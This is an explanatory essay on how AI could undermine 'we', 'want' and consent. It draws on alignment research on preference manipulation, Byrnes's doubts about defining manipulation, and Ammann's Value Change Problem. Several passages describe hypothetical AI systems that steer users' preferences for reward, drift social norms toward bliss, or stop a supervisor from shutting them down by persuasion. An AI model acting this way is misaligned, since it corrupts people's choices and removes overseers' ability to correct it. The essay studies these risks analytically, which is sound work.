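# How advanced AI could alter collective identity, human preferences and valid consent

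## What "we", "want" and "consent" mean, and what depends on them

People who propose giving an AI system more power over some part of life often justify it by saying that those affected want it and have agreed to it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether that justification still works when the system can influence what people want, how they come to agree, and whom they include in "we". Their work draws on old arguments in political philosophy about consent and self-government, and on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

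The justification is that an act is permissible because the group it affects wants it and has agreed to it. "We" identifies whose wishes count, "want" gives a reason for the act, and "consent" answers the complaint that someone imposed it. A gap in any of the three weakens the justification. For example, a council that builds a bypass because "we agreed to it" has given little justification to the villagers along the route who had no vote.

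Law, government, private life and AI alignment all rely on these concepts. Pozen and Levinson (2026) observe in *Disconsents* that most of international law presupposes the consent of sovereign states, and they cite the Declaration of Independence for the same idea in American government. Garzón, Suárez Muñoz and Rodríguez Hannikainen note in *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent* that medical care, the use of personal data and sexual relationships also require consent. AI alignment relies on "we" and "want". Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, gives its usual definition as making powerful AI do "what we humans want it to do", but objects that the phrase is less well defined than it looks, because people disagree about values more than they tend to realise.

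### The concepts in plain words

A preference is a person's ranking of options, shown in what they choose or say. A commuter who takes the train whenever both the train and the bus are running prefers the train or, in everyday language, wants to take it. Decision theorists usually assume that such rankings are complete, meaning that the person can rank any two options, and transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to driving also prefers the train to driving. Real people's rankings often fail to meet either condition, especially for options they have never thought about. The concept is also narrow. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, point out that "welfare" in the standard theorems of economics refers to what people are disposed to buy, regardless of how much pleasure they get from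 it.

A value is what a person believes is worth wanting, and it can conflict with what they want at the moment. Someone who watches videos past midnight while believing that sleep matters more has a preference that conflicts with their values. They may also have a meta-preference, which is a preference about their own preferences, such as a wish to lose the taste for late-night videos. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conflict that an AI designer has to deal with. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant cannot obey both instructions, and a rule to do what Alice wants does not determine which one it should follow.

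Collective identity is the shared understanding by which people count themselves as one group that can decide and act as "we". The owners of flats in one building have it when they vote to mend the roof and everyone pays, including those who voted against, whereas passengers on a bus do not. Without such an understanding, adding up what individuals want does not show what they want as a group. Even where a group exists, the total can mislead. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho (2026) used open-ended answers to study what people ask of AI systems, and found that they define an apparently shared value like truthfulness in different and conflicting ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training models on human ratings, lets the majority's preferences absorb the minority's.

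Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A surgeon who cuts into a patient commits an assault unless the patient has agreed, and a signature obtained by hiding the risks does not make the surgery permissible. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard University, says that consent presupposes a subject who can understand what they are agreeing to and can decline without coercion. People disagree about how much understanding and freedom to decline are needed, especially when one party is far more powerful. Consent is also distinct from wanting. Someone can consent to an operation they dread, or badly want a loan without accepting its terms.

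### Changed facts, spoiled evidence, unstable concepts

AI could affect each of these concepts by changing the facts, making the evidence unreliable, or making the concept unstable. A concept is unstable when applying it no longer gives people a clear answer in cases where a decision depends on it.

| | The facts change | The evidence misleads | The concept becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" | Neighbours who ran things together come to see themselves as customers of one service | Automated accounts write most of what looks like public opinion | The electorate would have to include minds that can be copied at will |
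| "Want" | Viewers come to prefer short clips to films | Survey answers follow the wording of the question | The options lie beyond anything the person could grasp and remain the same person |
| "Consent" | Patients accept a machine's diagnosis that they would once have refused | A click on "accept" records agreement to terms nobody read | One party can foresee and arrange whatever answer the other will give |

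*Constructive Alignment (2026)* gives a clear example of changed facts. A recommender system that optimises for immediate enjoyment shows more and more short, fast clips. Attention spans may shorten, and people may engage less with longer material. The resulting taste is an endogenous preference, meaning one produced in part by the system meant to serve it. The paper treats preference change as natural, and its concern is with shifts that are large or rapid, that come mainly from the system, and especially that leave the person worse off. The concept of wanting is not in doubt here, because an observer can still report that the viewer now prefers clips, date the change and argue about whether it was good.

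Evidence about what people want can be misleading even when their wants have not changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* cites Converse's 1964 finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Most people will agree that an AI should "respect autonomy", for example, but they may have no settled attitude on the matter. The paper proposes testing for this with pairs of equivalent statements. "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" should get the same support, and a gap between them would show that the wording had affected people's answers.

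*Consent across power differentials* describes a harder version of the problem. A babysitter knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. Whatever sign of the child's wishes the sitter decides to respect, the sitter can cause that sign, even by accident and with the best intentions. So far this is a problem of evidence, since the child may still have wishes that the sitter cannot reliably identify. The essay also raises the possibility that wishes are not real enough to be a target of respect. That claim needs a separate argument because it is about the concept of a wish.

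Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* comes closer to supplying one. He imagines humans who exist to serve ants, and a council that must work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at near the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has meaning, because ants able to grasp it would have to be different from actual ants. Observing ants further would not help. The analogy is with AI that is to people roughly what people are to ants, so it applies to human wants only when the options are that far outside human understanding.

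Risse identifies another source of instability in these concepts. People developed many moral and legal terms for embodied beings with one continuous life, but an AI system can run in parallel copies, merge with another, or pause and resume. These terms may not fit AI systems, even if philosophers settle every dispute about what they mean for humans.

A change in the facts does not by itself make a concept unstable. Schooling, marriage, illness and advertising have always changed what people want, and nobody concludes that "want" has lost its meaning. To show instability, a critic would need cases in which there is no good answer to what the person wants, for example because equally fair ways of asking produce opposite replies and there is no reason to prefer either. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions, however much, does not show that. A concept can also be unstable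 without any change in the facts. Conitzer's question about the ants would be just as obscure if no human had ever influenced an ant.

### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

If an AI shapes the wants by which people judge it, satisfying those wants is weak evidence that it serves people well. Users' satisfaction is evidence that an adviser is good only to the extent that a bad adviser would satisfy fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good adviser satisfies 90 per cent of its users and a bad one satisfies 30 per cent. A user is then three times as likely to be satisfied with the good adviser. If the bad adviser also changes what its users want, so that 85 per cent end up satisfied, the ratio drops from 3 to about 1.06, and a user's satisfaction is almost no evidence that the adviser is good.

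Carroll and colleagues show how ordinary training objectives can reward this kind of adjustment. The standard model of a learning agent, the Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single fixed reward function. Their version adds the person's "cognitive state" (preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI's actions can change. Each cognitive state has its own reward function.

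In their simplest example, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the moment he gives it, its best policy for any period longer than two steps is always to influence him. Over three steps, for example, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Bob's later ratings accurately report what he wants at the time, but they are poor evidence that the system did him any good.

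Holding the system to Bob's original wants also causes a problem. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep feeding him conspiracies indefinitely, an effect Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compared eight objectives and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is so risk-averse that doing nothing is the only optimal choice in many settings. Bob's case is a toy example, which shows that an incentive to influence people can exist but not that deployed systems act on it. Carroll and colleagues add that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether it is corruption or education.

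The same circularity can arise from a product's design or a profession's habits. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes systems that favour short, transactional exchanges and make long conversations hard to sustain. Users then have fewer long conversations, and observers take this as evidence that users prefer short ones. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a radiology department in which junior doctors learn from AI annotations and senior doctors lose their unaided skills through disuse. The doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from the confirmations. Agreement between the doctors and the AI would then be weaker evidence of accuracy than it was at the start.

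None of this makes influence harmful in itself. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that AI-powered "Choice Engines" could preserve autonomy while helping people overcome poor information and behavioural biases. Someone who stops wanting a loan after learning what it will cost is probably a better judge of her adviser than before. Distinguishing her case from Bob's requires evidence from outside the circle, such as her finances a few years later or the opinion of people who never used the adviser.

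### A town hands over its budget

Imagine a town of 1,000 adults who have all taken advice from the same AI for five years, on their health, their money and local affairs. They all vote on whether to let it run the town's budget, and an honest count gives 540 in favor and 460 against. The mayor announces that the town wants the AI to run the budget and has agreed to it.

Those 1,000 may not have been the right voters. Sixteen-year-olds will live with the result for longest, and it will also affect people who work in the town but live elsewhere. Another 81 votes against would have reversed the outcome. The town cannot settle who should vote by holding a vote, because it would first have to decide who could vote on that question. Digital minds would make the problem worse if any had political standing. Goldstein and Salib are confident in democracy, but they warn that AI voters could break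 the system because they are so easy to copy. If the residents had rejected the measure by the same margin, 81 copies voting in favor would have been enough to pass it.

Another question is what the residents would have wanted without the adviser. If 41 of the 540 yes voters, about one in thirteen, would have voted no without its influence, the measure would have failed by 499 to 501. Nobody can rerun the five years without the AI. A similar town that didn't have it would give an estimate, though newspapers, party leaflets and relatives would have influenced its residents instead, and they might well understand budgets less. For some residents, the question may have no answer. A woman who first learned from the AI what a municipal bond is might otherwise have had no view on borrowing.

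Whether the agreement binds depends on whom it is supposed to bind. Each of the 540 gave consent of a sort, and its validity depends on what they understood and whether they could comfortably have refused. The 460 did not consent to this measure. If it binds them, that is because they accept majority rule as members of the town, so its authority over them depends on what "we" means. *Consent across power differentials* also stresses recourse and room to change one's mind later, and these residents would be deciding whether to dismiss the AI while taking its advice. Trivedi and colleagues observe that, in practice, an arrangement coordinates people only while they go on accepting it, and that those who come to see it as illegitimate resist, work around it or withdraw.

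There are five competing views on how to judge such a case. The most sceptical is that once a system can predict and steer people well enough, "they want it" and "they agreed" no longer describe anything that could justify the handover. Others judge the process, and would accept the vote if the residents had been able to direct, stop and reverse the changes in what they wanted. Defenders of idealised preferences ask what the residents would want if they were better informed and had reflected more, and treat the vote as at most evidence of that. Those who judge by pleasure or well-being ask whether people's lives go better with the AI in charge of the money, regardless of what they want. Liberals such as Goldstein and Salib expect suitably adapted markets and democratic institutions to find and correct mistakes, so it would matter a good deal to them whether the town can still vote the AI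 out.

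## The view that these concepts fail when people can be predicted and steered

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) defends a version of the most sceptical view. He works on safety plans for "brain-like AGI", a possible future AI as generally capable as a person, with motives loosely modelled on human ones. Such an AI would have to explain things to people, and explanations can change what people want. Byrnes looked for a definition of manipulation that he could build into the AI's motives, so that it would explain things without manipulating people. He currently guesses that no useful definition exists, because people's idea of manipulation depends on a false picture of how they make choices. He says little about consent, but if nobody can say which influences on a person's wants are manipulation, nobody can certify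 that the person's agreement is their own.

### From an uncaused self to an empty concept

The argument begins with how people recognise a living thing. In *The Active Self*, part of a series on how people picture their own minds, Byrnes compares a rock, television static and a live mouse. People soon learn to predict a rock's movements almost perfectly, and they stop paying attention to the specks in static. The mouse holds their attention and keeps surprising them. They come to treat this surprisingness as a property of the mouse, although it comes from their own inability to predict it. When people cannot predict a creature's movements but can predict where those movements will lead, they say that it wants something. For example, an onlooker cannot foresee exactly how a man will reach for his coffee, but expects him to drink it.

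People then notice the same pattern in their own minds. Plans occur to them unpredictably and tend towards things they like. They infer that something inside them, which Byrnes calls the "Active Self", does the wanting. A choice seems to start there, with no earlier cause, so any explanation of the choice seems to make it less free. Byrnes says that when an empty stomach releases a hormone that makes him want food, he might see himself as somewhat "puppeteered" by the hormone.

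On this account, people see manipulation when they trace an action back to someone other than the person who performed it. Suppose Bob lies to a visitor about what a button does, and the visitor presses it. People trace the press to Bob's will and regard the visitor as his instrument. They also assign blame this way, holding anyone who tricks or brainwashes another person into robbing a bank at least partly responsible for the robbery. Similarly, an AI could stop its supervisor from shutting it down by disabling the switch, or by talking the supervisor out of wanting to use it. People regard this persuasion as an attack on the supervisor's will.

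An AI that models people well would find nowhere to stop when tracing causes back in this way. Bob's lie had causes in his biology, his upbringing and his situation, and so did the supervisor's wish to use the switch. Byrnes argues that the better one can model a person, the less coherent it is to say that a decision started with them. Programmers who write ordinary interface code do not ask whether they are letting the code realise itself. He suspects that increasingly capable AI systems would come to see people similarly, as systems that respond predictably to intervention.

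The last step in Byrnes's argument is a prediction about how AI systems' motives will develop, and he offers no experiment to support it. He expects an AI's desires to attach to the concepts it uses to understand the world. If it plans with a detailed causal model of people, and nothing in that model corresponds to "manipulation", a desire not to manipulate will not rule out any plan. Byrnes also reviews other researchers' formal definitions of manipulation and finds none that solves his problem.

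### Counsel, manipulation and drifting norms

"Counsel" and "manipulation", like "thrifty" and "stingy", also differ partly in whether the speaker approves. Byrnes says that people tend to call an interaction counsel when it seems good to them and manipulation when it seems bad. He adds that they should ideally judge it in advance, because a successfully brainwashed person will be glad of the brainwashing afterwards. He connects this use of the words to the picture of the uncaused self, in which people count a motive they like as part of their own will and a motive they dislike as an urge that intrudes on it.

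If the words partly record approval, then anything that changes what people approve of also changes what counts as manipulation. Byrnes's worry about AI follows from this. He imagines an AI that wants people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, which on its own might lead it to put everyone on a permanent heroin drip. The AI also cares about people's preferences and social norms, which is supposed to restrain the first motive. But it can influence those norms, so it could follow them at every moment while gradually, and perhaps unintentionally, moving them towards a world organised around bliss, and it would describe what it was doing as helpful advice.

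A made-up example shows how far this could go without any single violation. Suppose people think it acceptable to spend up to 5 per cent of waking life in artificial bliss. They will agree to any proposal from an AI that is within two percentage points of the current norm, and once they have lived with the change they regard it as normal. After 40 increases of two points each, the norm is 85 per cent. At the start everyone would have refused anything above 7 per cent, but the AI never proposed anything that people found unacceptable at the time.

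Real norms may resist this better than the ones in the example. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that most people know heroin would make them feel better but leave them worse off, and that they don't take it or approve of tricking others into taking it. An AI that had learned human standards might therefore recognise slow steering towards bliss as a trick. Byrnes accepts that the norm-following side of the AI might notice the pattern and object, but says it might not, and that he does not know how serious the problem is. The danger also depends on the AI having goals about how the world turns out, which Byrnes tentatively thinks it would need to do difficult new work. He declines to say whether any of this applies to large language models, the kind of AI people now use.

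### Values about things that turn out not to exist

The uncaused self is one case of a more general problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its ontology, the kinds of thing its model of the world contains. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goals again.

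Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) applies the idea to people. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, and its utility function, the rule that scores possible outcomes, takes those objects as inputs. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function now receives particles instead of coins, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

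Dai thinks that human values have the same structure. They take their inputs from people's everyday models, which contain a self, other people and inanimate matter. A selfish person gives special treatment to whatever the model labels as "self". A kind person responds to another's pain as if it were a label attached to that person. Physics contains neither label. People avoid the robot's fate because they keep the everyday model and use physics only where it improves a prediction. Dai considers this rather clever, but doubts that it would work in a future where people have vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. He also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists, in which case nihilism would be a reasonable response.

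People disagree about whether anyone has been through such a crisis. *Ontological crisis*, a reference entry on the web forum LessWrong, gives loss of faith in God as a clear example. Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of people and matter without God is much more like the same world with God than like a world of particles. Another participant says that learning that apples are made of atoms has never made them hard to eat.

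A comment on Dai's essay distinguishes learning that something is not fundamental from learning that it is not real. Coins are not fundamental, but they are patterns of particles, so someone with enough patience could rewrite the robot's goal in terms of particles. A goal about ghosts is harder to rewrite because there are no ghosts for it to refer to. Conitzer mentions in a footnote that people may care about what happens to ghosts, which puts an AI that knows there are none in a difficult position. Byrnes's argument treats the self that starts a choice as unreal, like a ghost. If it is more like a coin, an AI with a better model of people would still have something to respect.

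Conitzer's own argument for doubt concerns an AI that wants to do what people want and has options their concepts do not cover. It does not depend on prediction or steering. He imagines humans serving ants by the ants' own concepts, under several arrangements. In one, the humans kill anteaters and build bridges but never study disease, so they cannot help when a plague comes. In another, they may study disease but may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not treat the fungus, and many colonies collapse. In another, humans have more freedom and are rewarded for killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them. In yet another, the ant hill is sacred, so humans colonise the galaxy to protect ants who can never leave Earth, although some might have liked to.

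Each arrangement either withholds help that the ants badly need or permits something they would hate or might regret. The humans could give up on interpretation and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but Conitzer says this would mainly reflect their own conclusions about what is good for ants. He does not claim to have covered every possible arrangement, and he rules out cognitive enhancement. The argument also fails if people could, with effort and help, come to understand whatever a superintelligent AI understands. People can understand what handing over a town budget involves, but Conitzer sees no reason to be confident that their understanding could extend that far, and he notes that they still struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively after a century.

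### Whether a want with causes is one's own

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if earlier events determine every decision. They reject the standard that a want is someone's own only if nothing caused it. By that standard, nobody would ever have had a want of their own, and AI would make no difference, because parents, teachers and hormones already shape what people want. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) mentions two conditions that compatibilists propose instead: the right causal connection between a person's mind and actions, and the capacity to respond to moral reasons. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test that uses meta-preferences. Under this test, a person acts freely when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. A smoker who hates the craving fails each time they give in, while someone who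 works late because they care about the work passes.

The philosopher Eddy Nahmias gives a more recent version in Scientific American's *Why We Have Free Will*. He describes lying awake and considering different ways to begin the article. The activity of his neurons explains why he imagined those options. He denies that this makes him a "biochemical puppet", because, he argues, the causes in his brain were his thinking and did not compete with it.

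Byrnes agrees with much of this. In *The Active Self* he writes that if the laws of physics are deterministic, they predict that a person will think the matter over, consider their goals and then decide. The deliberation is part of the deterministic process that produces the decision. He leaves it to philosophers to say what free will is, but he objects to the ordinary picture, which he thinks has no room for an underlying mechanism.

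Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people hold that picture. In one study that Inarimori and colleagues review, students read about a supercomputer that correctly predicts that a man will rob a bank, twenty years before he is born. Of these students, 83 per cent blamed him for the robbery. When the computer predicted instead that he would save a child, 88 per cent praised him. Most also said that he acted of his own free will. Another study described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything. When asked in the abstract whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent said no, but when the question was about a man who murders his family, 72 per cent said that he was fully responsible. Byrnes ties his account to mainstream Western culture, but majorities in India, Hong Kong and Colombia also answered no to the abstract question.

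People seem to react differently to perfect prediction and to steering. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, found evidence that most people see no threat to free will in perfect prediction from brain activity, unless it also raises concerns about manipulation. This counts against Byrnes, because if people's idea of manipulation required an uncaused self, a machine that could foresee every decision should trouble them whether or not anyone used it to interfere. However, some researchers argue that participants in such studies grant free will whatever the story says, even when fate makes the outcome unavoidable. Such answers would not show that people have a worked-out view in which freedom and causes are compatible.

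Ordinary intuitions may not matter if someone can define manipulation without them. One commenter does this for deception, which occurs when one party says something false or misleading and the other predictably forms a wrong belief, then acts on it in a way that serves the first party's preferences. This definition does not require an uncaused will. It also reverses Byrnes's claim about prediction, because a better model of people makes the definition easier to apply. An AI that understood Bob's visitor well would know that the visitor would have left the button alone if he had known what it did. Byrnes replies that he meant the discussion of free will to leave open whether a definition exists. Everyone can be confident that socks exist without being able to define them, but he thinks nobody is entitled to the same confidence about manipulation.

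The harder cases involve no falsehood. Suppose an adviser has twenty true and relevant facts about a proposed reservoir, and a resident has time to hear six. The adviser can predict that one set of six will lead her to support the reservoir and another to oppose it. In both cases she weighs what she hears and responds to reasons. Her opinion meets the usual compatibilist conditions, yet the adviser chose it. Frankfurt's test does not help either if the adviser can also change which desires she is glad to have. Compatibilists have a good answer to the claim that a want is less one's own merely because it has causes. They still need to say which causes make it less one's own, and that is harder to do when an adviser can predict the result of every honest conversation.

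### Non-manipulation inside a single mind

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that a useful concept of non-manipulation probably exists, and that a capable AI would need it for its own purposes. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he argues that a natural design for a general intelligence is a problem-solver that divides a difficult problem into smaller ones and passes each to another copy of itself. A copy working on goal A could sometimes do better by overwriting the goal of the copy working on B, so that both would work on A. If this happened constantly, the system could not finish any complicated task. A general intelligence built this way must therefore have some rule that stops its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that the rule has a natural form that different minds would converge on, but he admits that his argument does not show what the rule is.

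If he is right, Byrnes's argument fails at its last step, because the concept would be part of the AI's own working knowledge no matter how confused people are about free will.

Byrnes doubts that minds have separate parts of this kind. He imagines someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but shrink it. The person does not stop caring how they look in order to solve the problem. In this example, looking nice is the only thing they care about, and that goal stays active in the background while they think about drying. Byrnes compares this to examining one corner of a large painting with the rest of the picture in mind. Wentworth replies that the drying task would take over the person's attention without deleting the other goal, and that people constantly get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was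 for. Byrnes grants that this happens, but says that people later notice the failure and learn from it.

He concludes from the exchange only that an AI should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind, drop ideas that would offend the supervisor, and learn from its mistakes. This raises his original difficulty again, because the AI can change those preferences.

The comparison with a single mind may also be too narrow. The parts of the mind Wentworth describes all work for one overall goal, and that goal determines whether one part has interfered with another. A person and an AI need not share a goal, and the person's goals may be unsettled. Byrnes makes a similar point about an AI that wants only paperclips, which would protect its goal from interference because losing it would mean fewer paperclips. People who object to manipulation are often still working out what they want, and they care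 how that process goes. A rule that protects fixed goals would not cover how an AI should treat them.

### People help one another with the same faulty picture

Friends, doctors and teachers help people every day, though few of them have a correct theory of the will. Byrnes raises this objection himself. Science and government have made great progress while nearly everyone believed in something like the uncaused self. A young AI might acquire the same intuitions for the same reasons, and might do a great deal of good before they caused any trouble. False intuitions can also be harmless, as when the moon seems to follow people walking at night because their vision misjudges its distance. Someone with that impression could still plan routes to the moon for NASA.

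Byrnes thinks the moon example actually supports his view. The NASA employee plans the route with physics and diagrams, without using the faulty impression. An AI that became very good at modelling people would likewise plan with its accurate model instead of the faulty one, and only the faulty one contains the concept of manipulation.

His other answer is that people who learn to influence others generally take full advantage of it and give it a flattering name. He points to the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which does not mention manipulation. This is thin evidence for a claim about people in general. Many people could talk an elderly relative into changing her will but do not, and others condemn those who do. They may hold back partly because human influence is limited. The relative has other advisers, who are about as perceptive as the person trying to persuade her,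 and she may find out. If so, human helpfulness is good evidence that the faulty picture works between people of roughly equal ability, but much weaker evidence about an adviser that can foresee her response to anything it might say.

Some commenters suggest working without a definition of manipulation. An obedient AI would be told not to do anything its user would regard as manipulation, and to report doubtful cases so that the user can decide. In one commenter's example, an AI that likes pink ponies admits that it keeps presenting futures in ways that make ponies look good, and the user can accept this or forbid it. Another commenter objects that the AI might arrange matters so that the user never asks about this, or so that someone more easily satisfied asks instead. The proposal therefore depends on the AI putting obedience ahead of its other preferences. With such an AI, people could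 manage without a sharp line between advice and manipulation, much as they do with one another.

### What the view would mean for "we"

Byrnes's argument is about individuals, so applying it to groups is an inference. In one respect it should trouble groups less, because people already accept that group decisions have causes. They know that a town council's chair sets the agenda, that parties apply pressure and that a good speech can change the result. They still distinguish a fair vote from a rigged one, using rules about who may speak, what officials must disclose and how to count votes. The claim that "we decided" never depended on an uncaused collective self, so learning that the decision had causes does not refute it.

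Steering is a more serious problem than prediction. The town voted by 540 to 460 to let an AI run its budget. If the AI could have produced either result by choosing which true facts to stress, the count would mainly show which facts it stressed. If it could only have predicted the result, the count would be as informative about the residents as any other vote. The sceptical conclusion therefore requires an adviser with enough influence to decide the outcome, and an AI that had been everyone's sole adviser for five years might have that influence.

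Gradual changes in norms would be harder for a group to detect than for one person. Someone whose views have shifted can notice the change by comparing their views with those of friends. If the same adviser has shifted everyone's views by the same amount, the friends will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This could happen without anyone experiencing anything they would call manipulation. This argument, too, is an inference from Byrnes's worry about norms, and it assumes that one system, or several with similar leanings, advises nearly everybody.

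A commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that there is any prior group will for an adviser to respect. For example, a busload of strangers might tour Italy with a translator they trust. The country is large and the trip is short, so there is no single route that all the passengers would prefer on reflection. Where they go depends on the order in which they consider the options, and largely on the translator's idea of what the group values. Even reading every passenger's mind would not reveal the route the group truly wants, because there isn't one. The same would be true if the passengers had only a map, so this vagueness about what "we" want is older than AI. An AI translator would add a single party that decides for everyone what the group's wishes leave open.

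Dai expects the everyday model to handle copies and merged minds badly. Such minds would also leave it unclear how many voters there are, and a more accurate model of physics would not settle the number.

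## The view that the process of change decides

Compatibilists still have to say which causes make a want less a person's own. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on AI alignment, Nora Ammann (2023) judges a change in someone's values by how it came about rather than by the values that result. She counts the change as legitimate to the extent that the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

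Her argument has three premises: (1) human values are malleable, (2) some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and (3) AI systems can affect which changes occur, and will do so more as they become more capable. She concludes that AI designers must avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones, and she calls this the Value Change Problem. Byrnes's argument threatens the second premise, which requires a difference between people steering themselves and someone else steering them.

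### How values change

In *Premise one* (2023), Ammann describes three kinds of change. Anna stops eating meat because she has come to think animals matter morally, so a new value replaces an old one. Bob has always valued courage and comes to value compassion as well. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

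These are real changes only if they could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. Saying that the adult's view was present in the child all along would not help anyone predict which view the child will adopt. Ammann also argues that people regularly meet situations they have never thought about. Reliable contraception, for example, raised questions about sex, marriage and the position of women, and many people had no settled attitude to them. They had to form one, which she counts as a change in values.

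She thinks the premise about AI needs little argument. People's values change when they reflect, learn things and have new experiences, and AI already affects all three through media, advertising, education and personal assistants. Experiments are needed to measure how large the effects are.

### Why the new values cannot settle the matter

A change in a person's values also changes the standard for judging that change, so it is hard to say whether the new values are better than the old ones. Ammann takes this problem from the philosopher L. A. Paul.

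Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, imagines that someone has a single chance to become a vampire, one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. The person's friends and relatives have all done it and say it is fabulous. Paul (2019) stresses that, even with these reports, no human can know what being a vampire is like before becoming one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that people who go through such experiences learn something they could not have learned any other way, and their core preferences change. Paul's main real example is having a first child.

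In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. The theory has no rule for which values to use when the choice will change them. Suppose a woman values her present life at 60 and life as a parent at 40. If she had a child, she would value parenthood at 90 and her old life at 30. She should stay childless if she uses her present values and have the child if she uses her later ones. Being certain about all four numbers would not settle which values to use.

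The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. In a simplified version with only the woman's present and later values, having the child scores higher whenever her present values get less than three-quarters of the weight. But she still has to choose the weights, and adding the values makes sense only if 60 on one scale means the same as 60 on the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that the method treats a future self like a third party.

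Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance, since caring for a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. Even if they are right, the woman's two sets of values still conflict. Ammann judges the process of change, so she does not have to choose between the two sets.

Paul's cases leave it unclear whether anyone can change their own values for a reason. If people could only choose such a change blindly, "directing" it would mean little more than agreeing to it. Ammann relies here on Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration*. A student who does not much enjoy classical music may take a course on it because she senses that she is missing something. She cannot yet say what, because if she could, she would already value the music. Callard calls reasons of this kind "proleptic", meaning that they rest on a partial and indirect grasp of something good, and she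 thinks acting on them is rational. Thomason, in a review of *Aspiration*, applies this to parenthood. People imagine being parents, read about it and watch other people's children before they decide, so the decision comes partway through a longer change.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* agrees that Callard has found something real but finds her theory baffling. On its reading, her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Plenty of people come to love music because they enjoyed a song. If legitimate change required the effortful self-improvement Callard describes, much harmless change would not qualify.

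### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann's main examples all end with the same new value, so any difference between them must come from the process. In one, Daniel finds jazz boring and has slept through part of a concert. But his friend loves it, and Daniel suspects there is something in it he has not yet heard. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to concerts, free to stop at any point. At first he struggles to concentrate, but he gradually comes to appreciate the music deeply.

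Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love jazz. She may have gone freely to the first meetings, but after that the cult's methods make it harder for her to think about what is happening and to leave. Ammann expects nearly everyone to find Elsa's change objectionable and Daniel's acceptable, even if they have no view on the merits of jazz.

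Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed, going to jazz concerts and reading books about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley did not seek the music out, the company chose its algorithm mainly to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Still, Finley's case is far from what the cult did to Elsa.

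These three complaints about Finley's case are not equally strong. Someone who hears jazz through a neighbour's wall and grows to love it has not sought it out either, and a record shop also makes money from the tastes it encourages. Compulsion is more serious, because it affects whether Finley can stop. An observer could partly check this by seeing whether Finley watches less after deciding to.

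A commenter on Ammann's posts doubts that cults are a good example, claiming without a source that a cult does well to keep one per cent of its recruits. The commenter adds that people take on the values of almost any group they join. In the commenter's view, they only pretend to hold the values at first, but because others notice pretence, they come to hold them sincerely. A new job or a university can have this effect on someone who never set out to change. If most values change this way, most cases resemble Finley's more than Daniel's, and the test's result will usually be a matter of degree.

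### The fox and the grapes

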